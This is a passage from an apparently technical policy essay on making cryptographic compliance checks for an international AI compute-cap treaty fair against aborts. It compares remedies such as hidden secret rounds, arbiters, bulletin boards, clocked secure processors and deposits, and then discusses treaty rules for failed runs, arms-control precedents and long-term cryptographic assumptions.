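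This is only a sketch of a proof, but it resembles one of the oldest results on fairness. Agrawal and Prabhakaran trace the subject back to Even and Yacobi, who argued informally that two parties can't exchange digital signatures fairly. An authenticated compliance bit is much like a signature, since its owner can produce or withhold it but can't fake it. The same reasoning applies to two states that want to release their zero-knowledge proofs simultaneously, because a violator can't produce a valid proof and a compliant state can withhold one.

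## Ways to prevent or limit the gain from aborting

A fixed cap with unchecked inputs needs no remedy, because Gordon and colleagues' four-message protocol for AND is already completely fair. Complete fairness is impossible for a relative cap, a swap of compliance bits or an exchange of proofs, and probably also for a check that accepts only authenticated inputs. For these cases, cryptographers have developed remedies that allow a small chance of a successful abort or rely on something outside the protocol, such as an arbiter, special chips or money.

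### Hiding the answer among fakes

*Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2010) describes a protocol in which the two parties exchange answers for many rounds without knowing which round first contains the real one. It resembles the secret-round protocol that Gordon and colleagues used for a few special functions, but it works for far more functions. The parties choose a number p, and a cheater's chance of gaining from an abort is at most 1/p.

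In the earlier example of a relative cap, totals range from 1 to 9 in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, and each state's limit is 1.5 times the other's total. A's total is 6 and B's is 5, so the real answer is 1. The number of rounds is p times the number of possible totals, so p = 100 gives 900 rounds.

As in the earlier protocol, each state sees fake answers until the secret round. Each fake is computed from the state's own total and a random total for its rival. If one state quits, the other outputs the last answer it read. A reads first in every round, so only A can gain by quitting, and only in the secret round. A can't recognise that round by getting a 1, because when its total is 6, two-thirds of its fakes are also 1s.

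Gordon and Katz prove that the cheater aborts in the secret round with probability at most 1/(αr), where r is the number of rounds and α is the chance that a fake matches the real answer. For A this limit is 1 ÷ (⅔ × 900), or 1 in 600. The worst case is a state with a total of 1, which sees a 1 in only one of nine fakes and could succeed 1 time in 100. If each round takes a quarter of a second, the exchange lasts less than four minutes. A state that tried this at every monthly check would need more than eight years, on average, to succeed once, and its rival would see every attempt.

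With full 87-bit totals, the same method would need about 1.5 × 10²⁸ rounds. Gordon and Katz have a second version for such cases. It replaces a fraction 1/p of A's fakes with random answers and runs for p² rounds per possible answer. For a yes-or-no answer and p = 100, it takes 20,000 rounds, or about 83 minutes.

The second version may also help with authenticated inputs, though nobody appears to have published this application. A random guess at B's input would almost never have a valid signature, so nearly all of A's fakes would be 0s. The random replacements turn one fake in 200 into a 1. If both states complied and A quits at the first 1 it sees, that 1 is the real answer only about 1% of the time. If B broke the cap and quits early, A outputs a stray 1, and wrongly passes B, at most 0.5% of the time. The states would be accepting a small risk of a false pass to keep the risk of a successful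 abort small, which is the trade that the argument about authenticated inputs in the previous section seemed to require.

An older approach masks the answer with random noise that decreases each round. Gordon and Katz object that a party that quits in the first round leaves the other with an almost random answer. If the answer is yes or no, a violator could pass nearly half of its checks by quitting in the first round.

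Some computations can't be made partially fair. Gordon and Katz prove that if two parties swap long authenticated values, and each can recognise the other's real value when it arrives, one of them can cheat successfully about half the time, however many rounds they use. The same reasoning applies to two states trying to release their zero-knowledge proofs simultaneously, because anyone can recognise a valid proof. The states could instead enter their proofs into the joint computation and have it output only a yes or no.

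The method also takes longer with more participants. Beimel and colleagues extended it to larger groups in which fewer than two-thirds of the members cheat. If four states each enter a single bit and two of them may be cheating, their formula gives about 6.6 million rounds for p = 100, which would take 19 days at a quarter of a second per round.

### Letting both sides finish by computing

Gradual release limits a state that quits to a small head start in working out the answer. Suppose each state holds the answer locked with a 128-bit key that the other knows, and they take turns revealing those keys to each other, one bit at a time. If A quits when it still lacks 40 bits, B lacks 41. Each can then try every possible combination of its missing bits, and B has twice as many to try. At a billion keys a second, A needs up to 18 minutes and B up to 37.

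*Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* describes how to add this to Yao's garbled circuits without a third party. It adds steps before and after the ordinary protocol, and uses a special kind of signature to let each side check that the other has committed to the correct values. Without this check, a cheater could reveal random bits and keep the real key.

But the head start depends on how fast each side can compute. If A has 100 times as much hardware as B, A needs 11 seconds and B still needs 37 minutes. The state with more hardware may well be the one violating the cap, and it could use undeclared chips for this computation. To judge whether the exchange was fair, B would have to know A's computing power, which is one of the secrets the protocol is meant to protect.

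Time locks reduce this advantage. A typical time lock requires the holder to square a large number repeatedly. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a million chips are little faster than one. A faster chip still helps, however. If A's fastest chip is three times as fast as B's, A can open in one day a lock that takes B three days. Export controls on chips could create such a gap.

Gordon and Katz raise another objection, which applies to both kinds. The protocol doesn't determine when the remaining party should start recovering the answer or when it should give up. If A learns that B will spend no more than a week on recovery, A can quit at a point where it needs four days to recover the answer and B needs eight.

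Time locks could be tolerable between states with similar chips, because a lead of a few hours or days may not matter much for a compliance check. But they would be a strange choice for a treaty between governments that each suspect the other of having more computing power than it admits.

### An arbiter for emergencies

Two states could also agree on an arbiter that does nothing unless one of them aborts. Cryptographers call this the optimistic approach, and Cachin and Camenisch (2000), in *Optimistic Fair Secure Computation*, applied it to joint computation. A simple version works like this:

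1. The joint computation gives each state the answer in locked form. A holds the key to B's copy, and B holds the key to A's.
2. Each state encrypts the key it owes so that only the arbiter can open it, and sends this sealed key to the other with a proof that it is the right one.
3. The states exchange the actual keys. If both do so, the arbiter never hears about it.
4. If B takes A's key and sends nothing back, A brings B's sealed key to the arbiter. The arbiter opens it for A, but only after A has deposited the key it owes, which B can collect.

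The deposit in the last step prevents a state from going to the arbiter straight after step 2 and getting the answer alone.

The arbiter can be as simple as a decryption service with a known public key, as in Herzberg and Shulman's *Oblivious and Fair Server-Aided Two-Party Computation* (2010). In their design, privacy and correctness depend only on an offline set-up before the protocol starts, and the decryption service provides fairness. *Efficiently Making Secure Two-Party Computation Fair* (2017) criticises earlier designs in which the arbiter may have to redo almost the whole computation. This would be a serious burden for a large calculation, but redoing a compliance check with 175 AND gates would take a fraction of a second. More worryingly, the same paper finds that most existing designs rely on an incomplete style of security proof, which can leave the whole protocol insecure.

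Two rival states would find it harder to choose an arbiter than to limit its work. *Fully-Secure MPC with Minimal Trust*, by Ishai, Patra and colleagues, studies a helper that takes part in every run. It shows that fairness is impossible in general if the helper shares what it sees with a cheater, even if the helper follows all its instructions. It also shows that one call to the helper is enough, and that the helper's work doesn't have to grow with the size of the calculation. In earlier one-call designs, that work grows exponentially with the number of participants, which hardly matters when there are only two.

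The states could divide the arbiter's decryption key among, say, five countries, so that any three could open a sealed key. A cheater would need help from three of them to open a key without the required deposit, and the honest state would lose its remedy only if three refused to help. This requires less trust in the outsiders than Sharemind does, because Sharemind's three servers hold pieces of the secret totals. A dishonest arbiter in a scheme like Herzberg and Shulman's could make a check unfair but wouldn't learn either total.

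### A public record that unlocks the answer

An arbiter has to make a decision after an abort, but a public bulletin board only has to publish what it receives. In 2017, Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, showed how two parties can use such a board to get complete fairness for any function. The board must accept any message, never erase one, and issue a receipt that nobody can forge. The protocol makes the receipt part of the key to the answer:

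1. Each state picks a long random number, called a token. An ordinary joint computation takes the tokens along with the totals. It gives both states the answer in encrypted form, a fingerprint of each token, and a period during which the tokens may go on the board.
2. The states send each other their tokens, and use the fingerprints to check them.
3. A state that has both tokens posts them on the board and gets a receipt. The encrypted answer opens only with the tokens and a receipt from the agreed period.

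If B quits after the first step, neither state has both tokens, so the answer stays locked. If B receives A's token but withholds its own, B must post both tokens on the board to read the answer. Once it does, A can copy the tokens and the receipt from the board. A state that has sent its token must keep watching the board until the period ends, because its rival could post at the last moment.

This requires encrypting the answer so that only someone with a valid receipt can decrypt it. One method is witness encryption, which lets anyone who can solve a stated puzzle read the message. Here, the puzzle is to produce the tokens and the receipt. Choudhuri and colleagues presented this version as a proof of principle, because known witness encryption schemes were very inefficient. Their practical version gives each party a secure processor that checks the receipt and then decrypts the answer.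 In tests with Intel's SGX chips, decryption took about 0.04 seconds.

For rival states, the most attractive feature is that the totals go into the joint computation and never into the chip, which limits the harm if a chip fails. A state that broke into its own chip could read the answer without posting anything, but it couldn't learn anything else or change the result. The back doors that worried Reinhold and colleagues would therefore do much less damage here.

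The underlying two-party protocol must still ensure correct outputs. *Hidden ∆-fairness* (Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on an existing board-based design that removes the fairness guarantee when the underlying protocol lacks this property. Authenticated garbling has it.

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest using existing boards, such as Certificate Transparency, a log of website certificates run by browser makers and certificate authorities, or a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, which they used in their tests. Bitcoin's receipt is a chain of solved computing puzzles, which anyone with enough hardware can forge in private. In July 2017, forging one block meant giving up about $28,000 in mining income, so the six blocks their software required would have cost about $168,000, a trivial sum for a government. The secure processor could use a clock to reject receipts that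 took too long to produce, and a forger would then need most of the Bitcoin network's computing power. A board whose operators sign their receipts avoids this problem.

The two states would need outside operators to run such a board. If either state could sign a receipt alone, it could open the answer without publishing the tokens. If every receipt needed both states' signatures, each could wait for the other to sign first, which is the problem the board was meant to solve. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) describes boards run by a group, where a receipt needs one more signature than the number of members that may be corrupt. If ten countries ran the board and three were corrupt, four signatures would guarantee at least one honest signer.

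Gaddam and colleagues also concede that a group with so many honest members could compute any function fairly on its own. A board would still have the advantage that its operators would never hold any part of the states' secrets and would usually have nothing to do. Choudhuri and colleagues include a shortcut that lets two honest parties exchange a second key and skip the board.

### Chips with clocks

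Secure processors don't provide fairness by themselves. A chip's owner controls its network connection and can cut it as soon as the answer arrives. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr) proves that fairness remains impossible for general functions unless the chips also have clocks that their owners can't alter.

If both parties have such chips, the chips can compute the answer and hold it until a set release time. Each chip starts with a delay so long that the answer would effectively never be released, such as 2⁴⁰ seconds (about 35,000 years). The chips then exchange acknowledgements, and each chip halves its remaining delay whenever it receives one, so 40 halvings bring the delay down to one second. If one party cuts the connection, its chip is at most one halving ahead of the other's. If that party gets the answer by round r, the other therefore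 gets it by round 2r.

Choudhuri and colleagues point out that the party that aborts can choose the length of the delay. If A stops with ten days left on its own timer, B may have to wait 20. But A must still wait ten days, and it gains only a ten-day lead in knowing whether B complied. That seems a small reward for an abort that B would notice immediately.

Bayreuther and colleagues are more concerned about deadlines. The quitter always gets the answer first and knows both delays, so it can time the abort so that its own answer arrives just before a deadline and the other party's arrives after. Their example is two traders who want to act before a stock market closes. Two states might face the same problem before the treaty's withdrawal deadline. In the improved design, the chips randomly choose the starting delays and how quickly they shrink, and hide these values from their owners. Half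 the time, the quitter isn't the first to get the answer.

In one example, the timers start at 16 and 64 rounds, each falls to a quarter of its value every round, and the deadline is round 6. If the party with the shorter timer stops in round 2, it gets the answer in time and the other party doesn't. If it stops in round 1, neither does, and if it stops in round 3, both do. It can't see the timers, so it doesn't know which outcome to expect.

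Pass and colleagues also prove that one clocked chip isn't enough for general functions. They consider two parties who want to exchange signatures. The party that sends the last message could withhold it and still have the other's signature, so in a fair protocol the other party must be able to get the sender's signature without that message. The same is then true of the message before it, and so on, until the two obtain each other's signatures without communicating at all, which is impossible.

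The argument fails when both parties have clocked chips, because each missing message can lengthen the wait until it becomes impossibly long. A party without a chip can speed up its own program instead of waiting, so the delays can't build up and the contradiction remains. Since an authenticated compliance bit is much like a signature, the result counts against a treaty in which only one state has a clocked chip.

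One clocked chip can still toss a fair coin, which would be useful for choosing audit sites. A's chip picks a site, sends the encrypted choice to B in, say, round 3, and shows the choice to A in round 4. A can block the message, but only before it knows which site the chip picked. If B has received nothing by the end of round 3, B picks a site at random.

The physical weaknesses of secure processors matter more in Pass and colleagues' design than in Choudhuri and colleagues'. Each chip in the first design receives both parties' inputs, so a state that broke into its own chip would learn its rival's total. The states could avoid this by running the joint computation outside the chips and using the chips only to release the keys to the answer, but no published treaty design does so.

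### Making do with one chip

A bulletin board can take the place of the second chip. Sinha, Gaddam and Kumaresan (2019), in *LucidiTEE*, showed that with a shared ledger, only as many participants need a secure processor as might be corrupt. For two parties, that means one. Gaddam and colleagues outline how this works when A has the chip:

1. Both states send their inputs to A's chip.
2. The chip calculates the answer and gives A a copy that only B can decrypt.
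3. A posts the copy on the board and shows the receipt to the chip.
4. The chip gives A the answer. B reads its copy from the board.

If A stops before posting to the board, neither state gets the answer, but once A has posted, both can get it. B doesn't need to post anything, and Gaddam and colleagues' full protocol doesn't use the board at all if neither state misbehaves.

The two states would need one fewer chip, but this would create a new imbalance because B's input would be inside a machine that A could take to a laboratory. For a fixed cap, B could limit the damage by entering only a signed compliance bit. A relative cap requires the total itself, so the version in which each side has a chip and neither chip holds the totals looks safer.

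A treaty with more members could use several boards. Gaddam and colleagues' protocol doesn't need a single board that everybody trusts, as long as each member with a chip shares a board with every other member. If a board fails, only the members who relied on it risk losing fairness.

### Deposits and penalties

Another remedy allows an abort to succeed but makes it expensive. *Legally Fair Contract Signing Without Keystones* describes schemes in which the party left without an answer has a digitally signed cheque from the other. In other designs, both parties deposit cryptocurrency beforehand, and the network's software automatically gives a quitter's deposit to the other party.

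A deposit of D deters an abort if

c × D ≥ s × G

where c is the chance that the cheated party can collect, s is the chance that the abort succeeds, and G is what the quitter gains if it does. Suppose a state would pay $10 billion to be the only one with the answer, and its rival has a 50% chance of collecting. In a plain garbled circuit, the state that decodes first can always succeed, so s is 1 and the deposit has to be $20 billion. If the states hide the answer among fakes with p = 100, s is at most 0.01, and $200 million is enough, as long as the quitter loses its deposit whether or not the abort works. That rule would also punish an honest state whose connection failed, so the treaty would need a way to deal with accidents.

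G is much harder to quantify. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that a party may value exclusive knowledge so highly that no practical penalty would deter it, and that in many cases nobody can assign the answer a monetary value. A government that wanted to know whether its rival had broken a compute cap might not think about the answer in terms of money.

Collecting the money would be difficult too. A company can take a signed cheque to a bank or a court, but no court can hear such a case between states without their consent and then seize the money. Each state would also worry about who controlled the deposit. The United States could freeze dollars, and a third country holding gold might side with one of the parties. Any state asked to leave billions abroad would remember that Western governments froze much of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. A cryptocurrency would avoid the need for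 a court, but both governments would have to entrust large sums to a network that neither controlled, in a currency that might lose half its value before the next verification.

### Comparing the remedies

*An Overview of Fairness Notions in Multi-Party Computation* (Strasser, 2023) compares many of these approaches by their guarantees and assumptions. For two rival states, the assumptions matter more. Hiding the answer among fakes, with a 1% chance of a successful abort, is a weaker guarantee than complete fairness, but it requires no outsider, special chip or estimate of the other side's computing power. It is probably the best starting point for a yes-or-no check. The states could add an arbiter or a board if they found outsiders that both would accept.

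| Remedy | Guarantee | Main assumption | Fit for two rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret random round | An abort pays off at most 1 time in p | Standard cryptography, and few possible inputs or answers | Good for a yes or no, but unsuitable for releasing proofs |
| Gradual release or time locks | Both can finish with similar effort | Similar computing power or chip speed | Poor, because computing power is what they dispute |
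| Arbiter after an abort | Both get the answer or neither does | A reachable arbiter that won't side with a cheater | Reasonable if several countries share the arbiter's key |
| Public bulletin board | Both get the answer or neither does | Independent operators, and witness encryption or secure processors | Reasonable, especially if the totals stay out of the chips |
| Secure processors with clocks | The other side waits at most about twice as long | Both have a chip, and each trusts the other's | Doubtful, because each state can attack its own chip |
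| Deposits and penalties | An abort costs money | A known price for the answer, and someone who can collect | Poor alone, but more useful with a secret random round |

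## What an abort would mean between governments

An abort may do less damage between governments than cryptographic theory suggests. Cryptographers judge an abort by how a single run of the protocol ends, and they consider the protocol to have failed if the party that quits has the answer and the other doesn't. But governments go on dealing with each other afterwards, so the state left without an answer can ask for another run, demand an inspection or leave the treaty.

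The simplest response is to count an abort as a failed check, so a state that delivers no result by the due date would be treated as if it had delivered a 0. Supporters of separate proofs already treat a missing proof this way. Under this rule, complete fairness hardly matters, because a compliant state that quits forfeits its own passing result.

Connections drop and machines crash by accident, and no government would sign a treaty that counted such failures as violations. But if the treaty excuses them, a state can read the result, abort before its rival receives it, and blame the equipment. The rival then has to plan as if the cap had been broken.

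### What a state gains and loses by stopping

A small model, worked out here from first principles, shows when each side of this argument is right. Suppose that A and B both complied and A has just read a 1. D is what A gains by leaving B uncertain until the next check, P is what A loses if B treats the abort as a violation, and q is the probability that B does so. A aborts only if

D > q × P

With D = 2 and P = 10 in arbitrary units, the break-even point is q = 0.2. If B treats half of all aborts as violations, A expects to lose 5 by aborting, so it finishes the run. If B treats one in ten as violations, A expects to lose 1, so it aborts.

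D can be positive or negative. It is positive for a state that plans to break the cap soon, which would like to know that its rival is still obeying the cap and would like the rival to know less. Most compliant states would want the rival to learn the result too, since an uncertain rival may start a large training run of its own. Their D is negative, so they need no penalty to keep them in the protocol. If A is compliant and reads a 0, it has no reason to abort either, because B already knows that it broke the cap and A wants the result on record.

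Technical faults lower q. Suppose A deliberately stops 1% of runs, and B treats each stop as a violation with probability equal to the chance that it was deliberate.

| Share of honest runs that fail | Chance that a stop was deliberate (q) | A's expected loss (q × P) | Does stopping pay if D = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.7 | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | 5.0 | No |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9.1 | No |

The changeover comes at a fault rate of about 4%, so reliable equipment is itself a deterrent. But if the threat of punishment works and A never stops on purpose, every remaining stop is caused by a fault. B then has no grounds for punishing any of them, so A can safely stop on purpose again. A treaty can break this circle by fixing B's response in advance, whatever B believes about A's motives.

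Research on compute verification offers little help with P. The analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten ends at the detection of a violation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts enforcement outside its scope. Scher and colleagues do list responses, including extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. It is hard to guess which of these a government would use against a nuclear-armed rival.

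### Violators, and states that want doubt

If the protocol accepts only authenticated inputs, a state over the cap knows before the run that the output will be 0. It loses P for certain if it finishes and an expected q × P if it refuses to begin, so it does better to refuse whenever q is below 1. At q = 0.5, the rule that stops a compliant A from quitting still lets a violator halve its expected loss by refusing.

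A compliant state might also abort to cause doubt, perhaps as a protest or to win concessions on something else. It doesn't need to see the answer first, so like the violator it can refuse to take part at all, and no fair protocol can prevent that. Fairness protects only against a state that wants to learn the answer and withhold it from the other side. That is probably the least common of the three cases between governments, and the treaty has to deal with the other two.

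### Fairness between rational players

Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players* (2012), also replace the malicious party with one that weighs gains and losses, but their deterrent is inside the protocol. They give each party four possible payoffs. For A these are:

| | B ends with the right answer | B ends with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A ends with the right answer** | a | b |
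| **A ends with a wrong answer** | c | d |

They assume that b > a ≥ d ≥ c, so A most wants to be the only one who is right. The gain D in the simple model corresponds to b − a.

Groce and Katz prove that, under certain conditions, some protocol without a clerk gives neither party a worthwhile reason to deviate. The main condition is that, in an ideal world with an honest clerk, each party does strictly better by giving the clerk its input than by walking away and guessing, when it knows how the other would guess. If parties can also lie about their inputs, telling the truth must be strictly better than lying. Both parties must also know how likely the various inputs are.

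The protocol hides the real answer in a secret round, like those in the previous section, and draws the fakes from the parties' own guessing strategies. A party that quits too early loses the answer and has to guess. Let p be the chance that any given round is the secret one if it hasn't yet come, m the smallest chance that a fake shows any particular answer, and u the best payoff from quitting and guessing. Quitting never pays if

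p < m × (a − u) ÷ (b − u)

Groce and Katz use the example of XOR with random inputs, where a guess is right half the time. Asharov, Canetti and Hazay had earlier set the payoffs at b = 1, a = d = 0 and c = −1, and found that no protocol could be fair and also right more than half the time. Groce and Katz point out that with those payoffs the parties have no reason to compute anything, because two guessers also average 0. If a rises to ½, guessing is worth only ⅛ and the condition holds. The formula then requires p to be below 3/14, about 0.21. At p = 0.2, a party that quits has at most a 1-in-3 chance of having done so in the secret round, so it expects no more than ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ⅛, about 0.42, compared with 0.5 for finishing.

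Two states that both want reassurance could well meet the condition, and the protocol would then deter an abort without needing a penalty. A violator with an authenticated input can't meet it, because it would rather abort even if an honest clerk did the computation. Groce and Katz state that no protocol can be fair in their sense when a party would rather abort in the ideal world, where there is such a clerk.

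Treaty rules could also undo the deterrent by accident. In the model, the game ends when a state quits, but if the treaty allows a rerun, a state that quit too early gets another chance. Reruns therefore have to be few. Treating unfinished runs as void would be worse, because state A could wait until the secret round had almost certainly passed and then quit, and state B would have to discard a correct answer it already held. B should keep its last answer for its own planning, while the abort separately triggers whatever the treaty prescribes.

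### Proving who stopped

When a run halts, a state that didn't stop it on purpose can't tell whether the other side chose to stop, had a fault or lost its connection. It also can't prove what happened to third countries, since both sides can claim to have sent the last message. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Honorific Security*, note that computations with large economic or political consequences, such as auctions and electronic voting, need results that the public can verify. A treaty has much the same need when a run fails.

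Signed messages solve part of the problem. If every message carries a sequence number, a time, a hash of the previous message and the sender's signature, neither state can later deny what it sent. Some protocols also give the victim of cheating a certificate that convinces outsiders without revealing the victim's input, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A state that knows this and wants to cheat will stop sending messages instead, because a missing message leaves no signed evidence against it.

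If each state posts its messages, encrypted where necessary, to a shared log run by other countries, everyone can see which state failed to post before the deadline. The log also shows how far the run had got, so outsiders could tell from the order of the messages whether a state had already received what it needed to read the answer. *Constant-Round Linear-Broadcast Secure Computation with Penalties* (2022) draws a similar distinction, making a party that quits compensate the others only if it stopped after learning the output.

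The log can't show why a message is missing, but a technical fault is a less believable excuse when the message is short. In a garbled circuit, the label that B returns at the end is 128 bits, or 32 hexadecimal characters, which an embassy official could read out over the telephone. A state that doesn't deliver it by any route within five days is probably choosing not to. A fault is more believable in a secret-round protocol, which needs a working connection to exchange hundreds of messages.

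### What earlier refusals led to

Arms control has had many aborts, although none involved cryptography. The Vienna Document lets 57 states in Europe, North America and Central Asia inspect each other's forces and exchange data on them. Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) recounts that Russia stopped hosting inspections in early 2022, before invading Ukraine, and gave COVID-19 as the reason. Belarus turned down a Latvian visit on the same grounds. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic countries request Belarus to provide additional explanations*, Belarus then had 48 hours to answer questions, after which the Baltic states could call a special meeting. The pandemic was real, which made it a good excuse, and the only remedy was more talk, so q in the model was close to zero.

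New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, had stricter rules. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* reports that the United States accused Russia of misusing a clause that exempts some facilities, and of missing a 45-day deadline to reschedule a meeting of the treaty's commission. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Lawfare describes this as an attempt to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine, which would make Russia a state that wants doubt.

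The United States responded in kind. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four steps: withholding data, notifications and missile-test telemetry from Russia, and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The United States kept to the warhead limit and promised to reverse all four steps if Russia returned to compliance. Russia did not, and each government was left with less information about the other's nuclear forces.

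Two years later, the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads during 2024. The department was highly confident that there had been no large breach, but thought Russia might have gone slightly over at times. A failed compute check would probably leave the same kind of doubt, since outside observation can miss a small breach. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement were overdue, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

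In the North Korean case, the discrepancy was found promptly, but the penalty was weak. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticed that North Korea's plutonium didn't match its declaration, and asked to see two sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's replies. North Korea first said that the sites were military and that the request relied on a third party's information. After the IAEA's board called for access on 25 February 1993, North Korea cited an American–South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war", then gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

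On 1 April, five weeks after its call for access, the board found North Korea in non-compliance with its inspection agreement. It separately found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. The board could make both findings without claiming that North Korea had built a bomb.

Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, describes what followed. The UN Security Council merely invited North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, but in May 1994 it unloaded its reactor in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. The deal that October froze its nuclear programme in return for oil and two new reactors worth about $4 billion, and put off inspection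 of the two sites for at least five years. Critics said the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started. Supporters could reply it had averted a war. Either way, q was effectively 1 and P may have been negative.

Scher and colleagues note that Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors eventually led to the American and British bombing campaign of December 1998. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking a much larger war, so a compute treaty between them would need penalties that don't depend on force.

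### Rules for a failed run

No published treaty draft appears to say what happens when a joint computation stops halfway. The model and the precedents suggest these terms:

1. **Fixed dates.** The states run the check on set days, say once a quarter. Failing to begin counts the same as stopping halfway, and exercises, epidemics and quarrels elsewhere don't change the date.
2. **Two reruns.** After a failed run, the states may try twice more on the same committed totals, with spare machines and a different connection.
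3. **A deadline.** If there is no result after five days, the state whose message is missing from the log becomes "unverified". As in the IAEA's findings, this is separate from a finding that it broke the cap.
4. **Inspection.** Within 24 hours, inspectors get access to that state's meters and committed logs, under the same secrecy rules as any other inspection.
5. **Presumed violation.** A state that refuses the inspection, or can't produce the records it committed to, counts as having broken the cap.

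The five days and the 24 hours come from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to open a suspected site. But the draft requires the executive council to reach consensus before an inspection. Because an accused state with a seat on the council could block that consensus, an inspection after a failed run should be automatic.

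Reruns resolve most accidental failures. If 5% of runs fail, an honest state with quarterly checks and no reruns would fail a check about once every five years. With three independent attempts per check, it would fail about once in 2,000 years. But faults aren't independent. If each one has a 50% chance of lasting until the next attempt, an honest state would still miss the deadline about once in 20 years. The fourth step should therefore be an inspection rather than a verdict.

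The reruns also shrink D. If A reads the answer and quits the first run, B waits a few days for the answer instead of three months, unless A keeps refusing. A violator that keeps refusing gets an inspection, which should find what the protocol would have found. The delay still helps the violator, because an owner can destroy evidence quickly, as North Korea did with its fuel. Earlier commitments would prevent the state from rewriting its logs, and the fifth rule would penalize losing them as heavily as failing a check.

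Another clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues could serve as a penalty that requires no finding of guilt. It requires owners to switch off AI chips whenever the available methods can't give enough assurance about their use. A compute treaty could apply this rule to an unverified state until the inspection ends. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, a million idle chips cost $48 million a day, and the state can end the loss by cooperating. Other states would have to check that the chips were really off, and a state that refused all access could ignore this rule too.

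If an abort automatically triggers an inspection, a hostile state could jam the connection to cause one, since it may want to see inside its rival's data centres more than it wants the compliance bit. The board's operators could reduce this risk by accepting messages over several independent routes, including by hand. If the log still doesn't show which side failed, the treaty could open both states to inspection, so that neither could trigger an inspection of the other without being inspected itself.

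## Whether states would trust the cryptography and the machines that run it

A state that joins such a protocol relies on cryptography that nobody has proved secure, and on the software and computers that run it. Each state can tell when the other aborts, but not whether the other has learned to break the encryption.

### What each part assumes

The tables of a garbled circuit are safe only if nobody can open an entry without the right labels. That usually means trusting AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (one that encrypts and decrypts with the same key). Oblivious transfer needs public-key cryptography. The version based on powers fails if someone can compute k from gᵏ, which is called taking a discrete logarithm, and current software typically does this arithmetic on elliptic curves with 256-bit numbers. Commitments rely on a hash function such as SHA-256, or on discrete logarithms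 being hard to compute if they have the form gᵐ × hʳ. The signatures on meter readings add another public-key assumption.

The symmetric cryptography looks the safest. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack on a shortened version of AES. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds and even then needs an impractical amount of chosen data. But software can use a secure cipher in an insecure way. *Better Concrete Security for Half-Gates Garbling* (Guo, Katz and colleagues, 2020) found that the evaluating party could recover all of its partner's inputs from common garbling software in about 2ᵏ ÷ C steps, where k is the label length in bits and C is the number of gates garbled over all runs. The paper put the cost at about $3,500 for 80-bit labels and a billion gates. Breaking a compliance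 check with 128-bit labels and 175 gates this way would take about 2¹²⁰ steps, which is infeasible.

The timing of a break also matters. A violator that can already compute discrete logarithms when a check takes place can open gᵐ × hʳ to any total and pass. If it learns how only in 2045, it can't cheat in a 2030 check, but it may still be able to read what its rival sent.

### Messages that a rival can keep

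Intelligence agencies already store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. The normal defence of encrypting the channel better doesn't help in two-party computation, because the rival is the intended recipient of the messages.

Suppose A garbles the circuit, and B keeps every message until it can compute discrete logarithms. B then needs to break only one oblivious transfer. It decrypts the label it wasn't supposed to get and XORs it with the label it did get. In the efficient kind of garbled circuit, the result is the secret string by which the two labels on every wire differ, so B can work out both labels for every wire. An AND gate gives the same output label for three of its four input combinations, so B can tell which labels mean 1 and recover every bit of A's total.

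A can't do the same to B, because the key P₀ that B sends is truly random and contains nothing to decrypt, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic protection, or statistical protection if they allow a negligible leak. (Authenticated garbling adds more messages, and the states would have to check that those don't undo it.)

Chor and Kushilevitz proved in 1989 that two parties who only exchange messages can't both be protected against a later break of the cryptography when they compute AND. The states could take turns having this protection, but each would then leave its totals exposed to such a break in half of the checks. It would be better for each state to enter only its compliance bit. If the result was 1, a later break would reveal nothing, because both states already know both bits. If the result was 0, a violator might learn decades later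 that its rival had complied.

The states would still need to tie each bit to a committed total. Commitments of the form gᵐ × hʳ are useful for this because they hide the total permanently: for every possible m, some r produces the same commitment. But they stop binding their owner once discrete logarithms become easy to compute, so the states would have to replace them before then.

If each state's input is a single bit, they don't need a garbled circuit. A can offer two messages, a 0 and its own bit a, and B uses its bit b to choose between them by oblivious transfer. B receives a AND b, which is A's bit if B complied and 0 if it didn't.

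A third country could even give both sides permanent protection, by a known method of preparing oblivious transfers in advance:

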